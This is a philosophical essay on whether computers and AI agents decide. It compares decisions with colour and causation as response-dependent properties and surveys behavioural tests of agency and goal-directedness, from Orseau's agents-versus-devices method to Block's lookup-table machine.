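
Interpreters face the chameleon problem too, because examining a system can change it. Asking a traveller whether she has decided on a flight may make her decide, and a question to a language model becomes part of the text from which the model continues. The corrected formula, however, has no implications for a system that nobody is examining under $C$, such as a program that runs overnight in an empty office.

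For judgements to make the facts and not merely track them, Wright requires four things:

1. A priority: anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the formula is true.
2. Substantiality: $C$ lists definite conditions, and does not just amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. Independence: $C$ does not presuppose any facts about which things have the property.
4. The extremal condition: nothing explains why the formula meets the other three better than the hypothesis that the judgements determine the facts.

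Wright thinks that colour meets all four conditions. Part of having the concept of red is knowing that red things look red in good light to people with normal eyesight. He can describe the light and the eyesight without assuming that anyone will get the answer right or saying what colour anything is. He sees no better explanation of this than that colour depends on people's best judgements.

Shape fails the first condition. A surface is roughly square if careful measurement would find its sides roughly equal and its angles close to 90 degrees. A surface that looks square but measures otherwise is not square, and people know only from experience that things that look square generally measure square too.

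We therefore need to know whether we can check for decisions without relying on interpreters' judgments, as we can check length with a ruler. On McCarthy's account we can, because a program either compares the results of its possible moves or doesn't, and an engineer can find out which. If competent interpreters said "it decides" of exactly the programs that do, that would be an empirical discovery. Including the engineer's findings in the interpreters' evidence would guarantee this match, but only because the interpreters would be reporting what the engineer found, as someone reading a ruler reports a length.

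But perhaps no check of this kind can settle whether a computer makes decisions. Dietrich and McCarthy could agree about every branching instruction in a program and still disagree about whether it decides. If neither is mistaken about the machine, one might think that some judgement has to settle the question, as it does for a colour on the border between blue and green.

Shape has another difficulty that carries over to decisions. To judge a thing's shape, an observer has to look at it from several sides, and its shape must not change in the meantime. Requiring in $C$ that the shape stay the same would presuppose that the thing already has one, which the independence condition rules out. Wright's remedy is to have several people look from different angles at once. Commitment also takes time to observe, since offering the traveller a series of savings tests her commitment only if she does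 not change her mind between offers. Nobody can make her each offer separately at the same moment, but an engineer can do this with software by starting several copies from one saved state and giving each a different offer. This is one of the few respects in which a machine's decisions would be easier to establish than a person's.

Wright explains the extremal condition with pain. If someone has the concept of pain, she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. This formula seems to meet the other three conditions, but she simply feels the pain, and her judging does not create it. A realist can similarly say that if interpreters agree that the checkers program decides, it is because they have noticed its look-ahead. I think this leaves little unexplained about Samuel's program. The colour model does better where people know the mechanism and still disagree, for example over whether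 a program that keeps no plan from turn to turn has enough commitment to decide.

Substantiality is harder to meet for decisions than for colours. An interpreter can be wrong because a human operator is hidden in the cabinet, because the moves come from a table, or because a comparison of flights is stock text that had no effect on the booking. The list has no obvious end, and a condition excluding every such trick would amount to "nothing is misleading the interpreter", which guarantees a correct answer by definition. Wright meets the same problem with self-deception when he discusses people's knowledge of their own intentions. He drops the condition that a person not be self-deceived and instead lets others presume this until there is evidence against it. That presumption rests on a shared life with other rational speakers, which nobody has had with a new AI agent.

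### Describing the interpreter without mentioning decisions

The argument so far assumes that we can describe the ideal interpreter without already knowing which systems decide. Wright thinks the equivalent assumption is false for moral judgements. To judge whether a remark was culpably insensitive, a person must know the facts, think clearly and have the right moral principles or feelings. Which principles or feelings are right is itself a moral question, so we cannot describe a suitable judge without relying on the kind of fact that the judgement was supposed to determine.

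An interpreter who is "good at recognising decisions" has the same defect. Describing the interpreter's background instead repairs it: an adult of ordinary intelligence who has made choices, has watched other people make them, pays attention and makes no logical mistakes. The interpreter must also have the concept of deciding, but Wright doesn't count this against independence. A person can know what "red" means without knowing the colour of any particular object, and Wright is not trying to define redness in other terms.

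The evidence has to be equally neutral. It can include a record of what the system did and in what circumstances, and perhaps its code, but not a list of what the system wants or intends, since the interpreter is supposed to work that out.

Choosing which facts to give the interpreter is not neutral. Mele would want the interpreter to know whether the system was uncertain beforehand, Shepherd whether it could steer its own deliberation, and Kriegel whether there was a feeling of commitment. Each of these requests comes from a theory of what deciding is. Giving the interpreter every physical fact about the system would avoid the choice, but we could work out what the interpreter would then say about decisions only by first working out the truth about them. The truth about decisions would therefore explain the interpreter's verdict, which is Socrates' order of explanation rather than Euthyphro's.

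Byrne turned this into a dilemma for interpretivism in general. If the theory refers to an ideal interpreter, it no longer reflects how people actually attribute beliefs, and if it refers to ordinary interpreters, it cannot allow for them to be wrong. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, thinks this dilemma is false. He combines interpretivism with dispositionalism, the view that believing something is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Roughly, ordinary interpreters' ways of thinking determine which dispositions make up a given belief, but any interpreter can be mistaken about whether someone has those dispositions. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, adds that without interpreters, a dispositionalist has no principled way to tell one belief from another, unless they adopt a theory of what underlies behaviour.

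If the same holds for decisions, people's habits of thought might settle that deciding involves, say, no longer looking at alternatives. Whether the flight-booking agent had stopped looking would then be a plain fact. This is plausible, but decisions would depend on minds much less than the colour model implied, because people also settled how large a rock in the sea must be to count as an island, and nobody concludes from this that islands depend on minds.

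### Causation as a precedent

Peter Menzies and Huw Price applied the colour model to causation, which seems to have even less to do with minds. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), they propose that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Pressing a switch causes a lamp to light because someone who wanted light could get it by pressing the switch. A falling barometer does not cause the storm that follows, since nobody could bring on a storm by pushing the needle down.

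The obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price answer that people learn this notion from direct experience rather than from a definition. From early childhood they do one thing and thereby achieve another, just as they learn what it is for something to look red by being shown red things. Another objection concerns events that no one can control, such as the friction between continental plates that causes an earthquake. They reply that the intrinsic features of such events resemble those of other events that people can use as means to an end.

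Both answers have counterparts for decisions. The formula for decisions contains the word "decided" on both sides, but people could learn the concept from their own experience of making up their minds and then extend it to whatever is similar enough. This leaves open which similarities count. A small model of two plates helps us understand an earthquake only if it shares the features that matter, and it is hard to know which those are without already knowing something about what causes earthquakes. The problem is worse for decisions, because the dispute is about which features matter more. Samuel's program compares possible moves, as a hesitating person does, but presumably feels nothing.

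Menzies and Price's account also moves the important perspective from a spectator's to that of an agent who might act. An account of decisions could do the same.

### The decider's own point of view

The view discussed so far makes decisions depend on an observer's mind. On another version, whether someone has decided depends on their own point of view. The two versions can conflict. A person alone in a room might have decided from her own point of view, although no observer would say so. An observer might also credit a chess program with decisions, although the program has no view of the matter.

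Wright's treatment of intention belongs to this second version. If a person has the concept of intention, attends to the question and is not deceiving herself, she intends to go shopping if and only if she judges that she does. He thinks her judgement determines the fact, although other people may overrule it if she keeps saying that she intends to go and keeps staying at home.

This can't be a complete account of deciding. The formula applies only to those who have the concept of intention, so it doesn't settle whether dogs, infants or the checkers program make decisions. A language model that writes "I have decided on the noon flight" is a harder case. If the sentence merely imitates what people write, it is no better than the label on Baker's bottle of poison. If it also governs what the system does next, it has some of the authority that Wright gives to a person's word. The system would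 lose that authority if it then went on comparing flights, for the same reason as the reluctant shopper.

Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, compare the experience of acting freely with the experience of colour. They use "secondary quality" in their own sense. A quality is secondary if experience presents something that nothing ever has, while the corresponding everyday judgement is about something else and is often true. They think colour is like this. A tomato's redness looks like a feature of its skin that is independent of observers, and no object has such a feature. The judgement that the tomato is red can still be true if it attributes only a disposition to look that way.

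Freedom might work in the same way. When someone raises an arm, the movement seems to come from them and not from earlier states of their brain, and nothing seems to have determined it in advance. If no one has that kind of freedom, the experience is an illusion, but the judgement "she did it freely" could still be true in a more modest sense.

Horgan and Timmons reject this. Their argument rests on the difference between not experiencing an action as caused by earlier states and experiencing it as not caused by them. Someone who reaches for a glass does not experience the reaching as a causal process, as they do the collision of two billiard balls, but it does not follow that the experience rules out a cause. It may leave open whether there is one. They argue that nobody can tell by introspection which of these descriptions is right, whereas anyone can tell by introspection that colours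 look as if they are on the surfaces of things.

They then give several reasons for thinking that the experience of acting doesn't indicate whether our actions have causes. A hiker with a boulder rolling towards her needs to distinguish what will happen anyway from what she can do about it, but she would gain nothing more from feeling that her own movements had no causes. People also find it very hard to form a clear idea of control that lies outside the causal order and yet isn't chance, so it is doubtful that every experience of acting presents such control.

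So they conclude that agentive freedom is not a secondary quality. Their argument from evolution is speculative, and they concede that opponents who think freedom is incompatible with determinism can explain the same experiences in another way. But the distinction between silence and denial is a good one even if one rejects the rest. If they are right, discovering the causes of a decision would not show that the feeling of deciding had been false, and the feeling would not be what makes the decision free. A machine without experience might still fail to decide, but not merely because something determines what it does.

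### Predicting what one will do

Some philosophers influenced by Kant think that a person has two standpoints on her own future, which she cannot combine. From the theoretical standpoint her future is something to predict, and from the practical standpoint it is something to decide. One might infer that decisions exist only from the practical standpoint. In a draft, *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that talk of standpoints causes more confusion than it removes, and replaces it with a distinction between two questions and the reasons that bear on them.

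Suppose a player expects to lose a match. She may have considered whether she will lose, using evidence such as her opponent's strength, or she may have considered whether to lose and concluded that it would be worth saving her energy. Only she can settle the second question, though anyone can ask the first.

Predicting that one will do something, however confidently, is different from deciding to do it. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them. But to walk intentionally, he still has to decide to walk, and he will decide for reasons that favour walking, not because of evidence that he will walk.

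This doesn't mean he must forget the prediction in order to decide. A woman may be certain that she will adopt a child, because a friend or therapist who knows her well has said so, before she has decided to. As she comes to see the reasons in favour, her confidence in the prediction can only grow. Hieronymi thinks that people confuse being certain of an outcome with believing that it doesn't depend on them. The woman is certain that she will adopt, but the adoption still depends on her decision. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on the person's decision, as when someone with a genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does.

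This is a persuasive case against separate standpoints, and it also suggests what to look for in machines. The checkers program goes by its scores and does not check its earlier games to see which move it usually makes. A language model is harder to classify. It might issue a command to book the noon flight because that flight meets the user's needs, or because such a command usually comes next in similar conversations. The command would be the same, but only in the first case would the system be doing something like settling whether to book.

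*Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further than the Kantians. It compares people to passengers in a car with a fake steering wheel, who watch the landscape go by, predict what will come next and experience some of their predictions as choices. On this view, making a decision is discovering which possible world is the actual one. In the discussion, the writer calls choice "one of the qualia", meaning that it exists only as a felt quality in someone's experience.

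In one of the essay's examples, twins who reason in exactly the same way must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each receives \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect. Since they reason alike, there is no possible world in which one cooperates and the other defects. According to the essay, each twin merely finds out whether she lives in the cooperating world or the defecting one.

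The essay is right that a twin should not count on an outcome in which the two differ. But she discovers what she will do by comparing \$1,000,000 with \$1,000, not in the way she might discover the weather, and she would have defected if the sums had been reversed. McCarthy and Drescher call this choosing. The essay also suggests that the twins would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading it, which makes sense only if their reasoning affects what they do. Hieronymi's volunteer is a further problem, because he knows in advance which world he is in and still has a decision to make.

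One reader objected that people, cats and driverless cars all decide things in the ordinary sense of the word. The reader also pointed out that the simile of the fake steering wheel only works if there are real steering wheels that drivers use to steer.

### What the parallel would establish

Suppose the observer's version is right after all, and whether a system decides depends on what a suitable interpreter would judge. Then "the computer decided" can be true in the way that "the tomato is red" is true, and it would be wrong to call it only a description. There are standards for judging colour, and a person who judges in bad light or with poor eyesight can get it wrong. Similarly, the people who credited the Mechanical Turk with decisions were wrong, and someone who hasn't examined a system properly might be wrong to deny that it decided.

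If decisions depended on minds as colours do, they would also not change with opinion. Wright holds that the judgements that matter are those of normal observers as they actually are. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, tomatoes would still be red, because people with the eyesight we have now would judge them to be red. By the same reasoning, a program that makes decisions today would still make them if everyone stopped thinking that it did.

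This protection works less well for decisions, because there is no settled norm. Human colour vision changes very slowly, while people who grew up with conversational AI may judge machines differently from Samuel's contemporaries. Simon Blackburn raises a related doubt about morality. He says that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible, and everyone would have become worse. Likewise, if everyone came to think that an ordinary thermostat decides, most of us would say that they had become gullible. An account tied to present judgements also implies that they would be mistaken, but for the strange reason that people today would disagree, when a better reason is that the thermostat compares nothing.

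The parallel also leaves open whether computers meet its condition for making decisions. A sceptic can accept the condition and still expect a well-informed interpreter to find that no computer meets it.

### Regress, causes and human decisions

An interpreter's judgement is itself a mental state. If having a mental state always consists in being interpretable as having it, then the interpreter makes a judgement only if a second interpreter would take them to be making one, and the second interpreter needs a third. Colour doesn't lead to this regress, because the experience of seeing a tomato as red is not itself red, so it doesn't need a second observer.

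One way to stop the regress is to apply the parallel with colours only to decisions to act. The interpreter decides *that* the system has made a choice, which in Holton's sense is forming a belief, not deciding *to* do something. The account of deciding can then take judging for granted. But it is hard to see why forming an intention should need an interpreter when forming a belief does not, and Dennett and Davidson do not separate the two.

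Another reply is that no interpreter has to exist, since the account refers only to what one *would* judge. This avoids an endless line of interpreters, but the account still has to say what judging is, and each stage of the explanation uses the notion of judging again. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* asks what role, if any, the interpreter plays in theories of this kind. If it plays none, because an interpretation is correct just when it fits the system, the regress disappears, but decisions no longer depend on minds. The resulting view is close to Dennett's real patterns. Mölder, in *Belief*, instead defends the claim that interpretation is part of what makes someone a believer, and anyone who agrees still has to answer the regress.

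Decisions also seem to be causes. The agent booked the noon flight because it had decided to, not because of what an interpreter would have said about it. A defender can again point to colour. A black car gets hot in the sun because its paint absorbs light, which is also why the paint looks black. Similarly, the comparison inside the agent both produces the booking and leads an interpreter to say that the agent decided.

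A participant in the forum discussion offers a more general way to treat high-level states as causes. Let $l$ be a detailed physical state and $t_L(l)$ the state that follows it. Let $f$ give the high-level description of any physical state, and let $t_H$ give the set of high-level states that may come next. The two levels are compatible if, for every $l$,

$$f(t_L(l)) \in t_H(f(l))$$

For example, the high-level state "settled on the noon flight" might lead only to "books it" or "finds it full". If the physics always produces one of these, the participant is comfortable saying that the high-level state is real and can cause others. The essay's writer accepts that one can talk this way, and that a decision can then count as a cause of change in the world. Accepting this gives up much of what the fake steering wheel simile was meant to show.

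Compatibility is not enough for causation, though. A shadow's successive positions fit the physics, yet none of them causes the next. For a decision to be a cause, changing it must change what happens afterwards, and an engineer could test this on the booking agent. Someone who accepts Menzies and Price's theory would add that causation is linked to the perspective of agents, so something that depends on minds can still be a cause. But they can't then explain agents in terms of causes without circular reasoning.

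Finally, the parallel with colours applies to people as well as computers. If a program decides only because an interpreter would say so, the same is true of the engineer who wrote it. A sceptic who claims that people really decide, while machines do so only because we interpret them that way, needs some further difference between them, such as Searle's original intentionality.

When applied to people, the observer's version has trouble with private decisions. Suppose a woman on a train decides to leave her job and changes her mind before the next station, without telling anyone or behaving any differently. An interpreter who knew only her behaviour would judge that she never decided, but almost everyone else would say that she did. A defender can let the interpreter examine her brain, but then the test depends on her internal states. The defender can instead let the interpreter take her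 word for it later, but that makes her the authority on whether she decided. For a computer, a log of its internal states could replace the brain examination. It is much less clear that a computer's reports about itself could have the same authority as hers.

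## What tests on behaviour can show

A person who cannot see inside a system has to judge it by what it does. Dennett described how people do this in everyday life by taking what he called the intentional stance, and since 2018 AI researchers have tried to turn that stance into a measurement. They have measured agency or goal-directedness rather than deciding. A system that decides usually has a goal, but a guided torpedo arguably pursues a goal without weighing any options. So for each test we need to know which features of a decision a positive result would support.

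### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" follows a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer lists possible devices and possible agents, gives each a starting weight, and calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Let $M_d$ be the weighted average of these probabilities for the devices and $M_g$ the average for the agents. If the observer begins with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives:

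$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

In one version, a description that takes $\ell$ bits to state gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler descriptions count for more. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the rule takes 10 bits to state and the goal takes 11, so the rule starts with twice the weight. An observer watches the thermostat switch ten times, and both descriptions give each switch a probability of 95 per cent. Then:

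$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{2^{-11} \times 0.95^{10}}{2^{-11} \times 0.95^{10} + 2^{-10} \times 0.95^{10}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The ten observations don't change the odds, and a thousand more like them wouldn't either. The observer needs a case in which the two descriptions lead to different predictions. One cold morning, the sun is about to warm the room. A goal-seeker that knew this would probably leave the heating off, so the probability of "on" under the goal description is only 5 per cent. The thermostat turns the heating on. The odds against its being an agent rise from 2:1 to 38:1, and the probability that it is one falls to about 2.6 per cent.

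But the observer could have considered a goal-seeker that has no information about the sun. That description gives "on" the same probability as the rule does, so the probability would have stayed at one third. The result therefore depends on what information the observer assumes the system has.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, while an agent heads for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, because few simple rules would have got it there.

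One path gave opposite results depending on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. If the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, the triangle was almost certainly an agent; otherwise, the device description fitted better.

The experimenters could also make the triangle follow any path they liked. A path that fits a goal may therefore show only that the person moving the triangle had that goal, as with the player hidden inside the Mechanical Turk. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out another limitation, that its tests all took place in small grids.

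The most revealing example for deciding is the Go program AlphaGo, which Orseau and colleagues discuss but do not test. AlphaGo contains a network that can play well on its own, choosing a move directly from the position without the program's look-ahead search. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the method favours calling it an agent. This is evidence that the network has a goal, but it leaves open whether the network compares the results of different moves, since the short description does not imply that it does.

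### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that looking at what a system actually does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water, and it fails the definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

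They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7 \qquad \text{left: } 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$$

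Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is still probably on the right, but the mouse now has a 70 per cent chance of getting it by setting off to the left. A mouse that runs towards the side more likely to have the cheese will keep going right. If the mouse instead learns about the ice from repeated trials and switches to the left, it is responding to the effects of its own actions.

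The experimenter can also find out which things the mouse values for their own sake. If the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

This test bears more directly on whether a system decides than the comparison of goals and rules does. McCarthy's criterion was that a system's selection should depend on how its options would turn out, and the experiment with the ice checks this from the system's behaviour. The experiment works only if the system can find out about the change. A mouse that keeps going right may be unable to adapt, or may not have noticed the change.

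If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape what the system does. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

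That result is a problem for anyone who wants to know what made a particular decision. When a finished program plays a game, its training is over and its designers may not be involved, but something still selects each move. A finished system may also adapt without further training. Suppose a user tells a flight-booking agent that the "book" command now cancels reservations and a "hold" command makes them. If the agent starts using "hold", it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, without any change to its network.

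Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, count this kind of adjustment to context as a form of adaptation. They build on the 2022 definition and require a system to produce actions directed at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when those relations change. They treat all three as matters of degree. The thermostat lacks the last two, and they say language models have only a weak form of the second, based on correlations between prompts and responses. But the second requirement concerns what a system represents internally. A model that switched to "hold" would give some evidence of meeting it, but a critic could still say that the model was only continuing the text in a likely way.

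### Scoring goal-directedness

Both of these methods sort systems into agents and non-agents, although the first attaches a probability to the result. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and it measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it is:

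$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}}$$

Here $U(d,s)$ is the expected value, judged by the goal, of taking action $d$ in situation $s$. The formula on the right describes a goal-seeker that tends to take better actions, and $\beta$ sets how strong that tendency is. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the real system, so a system that pursues the goal but often makes mistakes can still get a positive score.

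In their example, a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is a goal-seeker that also succeeds 80 per cent of the time:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum rises with the number of choices, because a longer series gives more evidence that the behaviour isn't due to chance. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the mouse wants the cheese very much.

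A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent avoidance is no accident either, though they mention the option of a negative score. A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the score depends only on how likely the mouse is to take each action. A mechanical mouse with two stored instructions, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", would get the maximum score without comparing anything.

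Among other objections, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one that is wandering if the experimenter takes the cheese away, because no path is then better than any other. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. This is a reason to test the mouse in more than one grid, since a mouse that wants cheese will show this in grids that contain some.

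The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can replace the cheese with another piece or with some other food, but each experiment leaves finer distinctions untested. Other animals add to the difficulty. A second mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival.

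Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that no finite series of tests will identify the exact goal. But the mouse that always reaches the cheese differs from the random one however we describe the cheese. A decision also doesn't require an exact goal, since someone can decide to eat the last piece of cheese without considering whether another would do.

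### Every behaviour fits some goal

The methods described so far begin with a short list of goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) do without one in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system only by its outward behaviour, meaning the probabilities of its outputs after every possible history, and pair it with an imagined environment that includes a signal for success. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, an observer can say without contradiction that it believes it is in such an environment and wants to succeed there.

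By this standard, one can credit every system with some goal and beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that for any deterministic system there is an environment in which its behaviour is better than any other. In the proof, the observer imagines an environment in which the system can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. One could then credit a falling stone with the goal of succeeding and the belief that it can succeed only by falling exactly as it does.

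Less contrived descriptions can also conflict. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and can't tell whether its first attempt worked, although such attempts succeed nine times out of ten. If the parcel has arrived, nothing the robot does now matters, so it should act as if the attempt had failed. An observer who sees it try again could say that it believes the attempt failed, or equally that it thinks the attempt probably worked but places no value on a second delivery, and so acts only on the chance that the first one failed. The framework of McGregor and colleagues permits both descriptions, and the robot would behave the same way under either.

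McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, since fitting some goal can't distinguish agents from anything else. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because their approach gives very little weight to a goal that just lists everything the system does, which takes as long to state as the list. Dennett could give a similar answer, because he required the intentional stance to add predictive power. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits this requirement and gives no way to judge which descriptions are better. They have therefore shown that consistency with a goal is too weak a test, but a test that rewards simplicity may still work.

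But then someone has to choose a standard of simplicity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of the question depends on such choices. Before saying whether a thermostat is an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes of its output, what counts as a meaningful goal, and how much its behaviour must change to count as adapting. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. Without a standard for meaningful goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal, and any behaviour would be consistent with valuing nothing, since every action would then be equally good.

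In their view these choices are arbitrary, so a system is an agent only relative to a frame. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

The objection is too hasty, because something can depend on a frame and still be a fact about the system. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are facts. Similarly, a thermostat by itself will not adapt to a cooler, but a thermostat together with its designers will. These answers don't conflict, because they are about different systems. Abel and colleagues also haven't shown that the choices are arbitrary in every case. They leave a rigorous definition of frames and a proof of their claim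 to later work, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A frame in which doing the same thing forever counts as pursuing a goal is plainly a bad one for finding out whether a thermostat decides.

### Whether language models choose consistently

Researchers can put choices to a language model in words, which they cannot do with a mouse. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited preferences from language models, computed utilities from those preferences, and concluded that the models have coherent value systems and do not merely repeat biases from their training. It also examined the models' political values and the rates at which they would exchange one good for another.

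One test of coherence is whether choices between pairs ever form a circle. Suppose a model chooses a morning flight over a noon flight and a noon flight over an evening one. If it also chooses the evening flight over the morning one, no ranking of the three fits its choices. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Ten options make 120 groups of three, so coin tossing would produce about 30 circles on average. Finding almost none would be good evidence that the answers are not random.

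A second test uses gambles. If a model's choices imply utilities of 10 for the morning flight, 6 for noon and 0 for evening, then a gamble with an equal chance of the morning or evening flight has an expected utility of 5, so the model should prefer the noon flight to the gamble.

A common criticism of such results is that rewording a question can change a model's choice, as Ward's remark about irrelevant features of prompts would suggest. A model can therefore pass the first test without having preferences about the outcomes. Suppose it always picks the first option, and the experimenter always lists options alphabetically. Its choices will never form a circle, and they will imply a perfect ranking in which "evening" beats "morning" and "morning" beats "noon". Reversing the list would reverse every choice. An experimenter therefore has to vary the order and the wording, while keeping the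 meaning the same, before reading the answers as preferences. This is difficult because a small change of wording can suggest a different situation.

In a simpler setting, a model's behaviour stayed steady under such changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones, varying the size of the grid and the number of obstacles. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the task, but it held up when they altered the grid in ways that left the task equally hard. They still thought behaviour alone was not enough to characterise how the model pursued its goal, and also examined its internal states. Steady behaviour in a grid does not show that a model's stated preferences about flights or politics would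 be equally steady.

A poor result can also be misleading, because a model may be pursuing the goal but lack the ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates lack of ability from lack of goal-directedness by first testing what a model can do on small subtasks, and then checking whether it uses those abilities in a larger task. For instance, a model might look up a fare correctly when that is all a user asks for, but book a flight without looking up any fares when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities, especially in gathering information.

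None of this settles whether the models decide. People make decisions even though their choices also depend on wording and they often do less than they could. Inconsistency does undermine explanations that appeal to a model's preferences. If a model would have booked a different flight had the user listed the flights in another order, we can't explain the booking by saying that it preferred the one it chose. Consistent choices could come from a stored ranking that the model never works out afresh.

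### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for a fixed time, say an hour. Only finitely many different conversations can be typed in that time. Programmers go through all of them and store those in which one party's replies are always sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

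His argument is roughly as follows:

1. The machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.
2. It would do so only by finding lines that other people had already chosen.
3. A machine that works in this way is not intelligent.
4. So the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

The same argument works for decisions if the table stores actions instead of lines. For every history of inputs, the programmers enter the action a good decider would take. This machine would pass all the tests above. A goal would describe its behaviour far more briefly than the table does, and its actions could get the highest possible MEG score. It would even pass the ice test if the table included histories in which the mouse learns that the ice has changed. Yet the machine never compares options, so if deciding requires weighing them, no test of this kind can guarantee that a system decides.

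It is difficult to believe that the machine decides anything when its programmers have already made every choice it will ever produce. Someone who thinks that deciding is just behaving in the right way will still reject the third step.

Dietrich made a similar point about his two multiplying devices, one of which adds while the other looks up the product in a stored grid. Somebody must already know the products to fill in the grid, so anyone building the lookup device first needs the adding device, or something else that can really multiply. Block's table likewise depends on people who can hold a conversation.

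But Dietrich concedes that if the two devices multiplied exactly the same numbers, took exactly the same time and gave off the same amount of heat, and nobody could open them, it would be irresistible, and reasonable, to say that both multiply. He rightly considers such a case extraordinary. The device that adds takes longer to multiply 4,000 by 7 than 4 by 7, because it has to add up 4,000 sevens, while the other only has to find one entry. An observer can measure this difference without opening either device. A realist can accept Dietrich's concession and still say that one of the reasonable judgements would be false.

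In practice, the size of the table is the best reason not to worry about it. A grid for multiplying every pair of numbers below 100 million would need $10^{16}$ entries, while the instructions for repeated addition take a few lines. Conversations are much worse. Suppose that a judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, and that there are 30 turns. The table must then cover

$$1000^{30} = 10^{90}$$

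different series of remarks, while the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. No existing computer works by means of such a table. If a system replies sensibly to remarks that nobody could have foreseen, it must be working out its replies somehow.

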